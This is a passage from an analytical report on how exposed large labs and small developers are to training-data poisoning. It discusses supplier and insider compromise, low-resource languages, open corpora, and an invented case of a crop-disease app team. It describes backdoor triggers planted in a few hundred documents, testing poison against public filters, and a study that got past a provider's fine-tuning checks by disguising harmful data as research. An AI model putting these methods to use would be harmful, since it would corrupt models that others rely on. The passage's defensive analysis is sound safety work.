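compared with 1% for a developer with a single source. But if that single source is compromised, all of the developer's data at that stage are suspect, whereas the chance that all 40 sources are compromised is practically zero. On these assumptions, the large developer is much more likely to receive some poison, and the small one is much more likely to have its whole corpus corrupted. Real sources aren't fully independent, especially if several of them draw on the same web archive.

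Which developer is more exposed depends on the attack. The large developer's 33% is the more worrying figure for a backdoor that needs only a few hundred documents. But some attacks work only when most of the data is poisoned, which may be true of attempts to change a model's attitudes broadly, and the small developer is more exposed to those.

Insiders could also alter training data without going through a crawler or a filter, and a large company has more employees and contractors who could do this. Landymore reports that Poison Fountain's members work for major US AI companies, though the claim comes from a single source who spoke to *The Register*. A large company can, however, require two people to approve a change. In a team of five, the same person may be able to rewrite the training data and be responsible for checking it.

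Large providers also let customers fine-tune their models, which gives an attacker another way to supply data. In 2024, OpenAI's checks stopped Bowen and colleagues from fine-tuning GPT-4o on their original harmful dataset. The researchers then added wording that presented the requests as safe research and mixed 2% of this disguised data with 98% harmless text, which passed the checks. Fine-tuning on the mixture cut the model's refusal rate on dangerous test requests with the same wording from 94% to 4%. This allows a customer to misuse their own copy of the model but doesn't poison the model for anyone else.

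### Smaller languages and published methods

Developers of any size may be easier to attack if they work in languages with little online text. Graf and colleagues are particularly concerned about groups that train non-English models, because attackers can more easily flood the text available in those languages. These developers also have a harder time buying trustworthy text. Brookings observes that local and non-English publishers are effectively absent from the AI licensing market.

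A university that builds a model for a small language could still seek the cooperation of a local newspaper or national library, and might get better terms than a foreign company would. It may also know the language's main websites well enough to notice a sudden flood of new ones, while a large developer covering a hundred languages may have nobody who reads this one. Both possibilities are speculative, but they show why the size of the language and the size of the developer should be considered separately.

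Graf and colleagues also warn that open corpora give attackers useful information. The groups behind Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb publish their data sources and filtering tools, so an attacker can test poisoned text against the same filters before posting it. It isn't clear how much this helps, since it made no significant difference in the researchers' own experiment. But they tried only one form of this testing with one language model, so a more determined attacker might do better.

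The usual reply is that openness also helps defenders, because outsiders can look for poison and work out which models it reached. Researchers could search FineWeb for pages from crawler traps because the corpus is public, and Graf and colleagues could estimate how many poisoned comments would survive because the Dolma 3 filters are public. Outsiders can't run either check on a company's private corpus.

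Both examples show that outsiders can inspect an open corpus, but they don't show that outsiders reliably find poison in one. A hidden trigger in 250 ordinary-looking documents could easily escape them. Secrecy makes it somewhat harder for attackers to rehearse an attack on a private developer's corpus, but it also means the developer's own staff have to find any poison without outside help. A small developer that builds on a public corpus may benefit from checks it lacks the resources to do itself, if someone does them.

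### A hypothetical laboratory and a five-person team

Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose AI model, and a five-person company makes an app for farmers that identifies crop diseases from photographs of leaves and suggests treatments. Every figure in this example is invented.

| | Laboratory | Five-person team |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | its own, for $300 million | none, uses a downloaded open model |
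| Fine-tuning data | 2 million examples from 40 suppliers | 50,000 photographs from one public dataset, and 50,000 treatment notes written by one commercial model |
| Cost of repeating the fine-tuning | $1 million | $80 for eight hours |
| Trusted data | backups, old crawls and licensed journals | 1,000 photographs taken and labelled by a plant scientist |

An intruder takes over the account that hosts the leaf photographs and replaces all of them before the team downloads the dataset. The team has no earlier hash to check the download against. If the intruder has mixed up the labels, the model will do badly on the plant scientist's photographs, and the team will notice. The team can then fine-tune on 800 of those photographs and keep 200 for testing. The app will be less accurate, but the intruder won't have influenced its new training data. If the intruder has instead planted a backdoor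 that responds to a small sticker on a leaf, the model may pass all 1,000 tests.

To do the same to the laboratory, the intruder would have to get into its storage or get help from an employee. If the attack affects only the fine-tuning data, the laboratory can restore a backup and repeat the training for $1 million. If it discovers after pretraining that someone could have rewritten the whole pretraining corpus, starting over costs $300 million, and the backups are useful only if the intruder couldn't reach them.

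**Bounded alteration.** This time, the intruder changes every leaf photograph slightly, adding a faint pattern that reveals the disease. The model is almost perfect on other photographs from the same dataset and nearly useless on the plant scientist's. The team can first compress the photographs, which costs almost nothing. If that isn't enough, adversarial training takes 88 hours and costs $880. It may restore most of the accuracy if the team sets the size of the changes about right and the signs of disease are larger than the changes.

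The laboratory is much less likely to be in this position because no single intruder can alter all the images it collects. If one supplier sends altered photographs, the model will often still learn the real signs of disease from other suppliers' unaltered ones. But if every pretraining image had been altered, adversarial training throughout would raise the cost from $300 million to $3.3 billion, so the laboratory would have to rely on compression or find other images. In this unlikely case, the team would recover more easily than the laboratory.

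The treatment notes all come from one commercial model, which someone has instructed to favour one pesticide maker. Each note is sensible on its own, and the plant scientist's photographs don't help because the fault is in the advice. The team could ask its fine-tuned model and the original downloaded model the same 500 questions and count how often each recommends that maker. If the figure rises from 10% to 40%, something is wrong with the notes. A second provider could write new notes for $500, at one cent each, but the team would have to test those too.

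If the same provider is one of the laboratory's 40 suppliers and sends an equal share of the data, its notes make up 2.5% of the fine-tuning set. A general preference for one pesticide maker would probably have little effect at that share, unless few of the other examples concern pesticides. In that case, the provider may have written nearly all the relevant advice, which would leave the laboratory no better protected than the team on this topic. The laboratory could find out by checking who supplied its pesticide examples. If the model the team downloaded already favoured the same maker, the team might see no change when it compares that model with the fine-tuned one, and so miss the preference.
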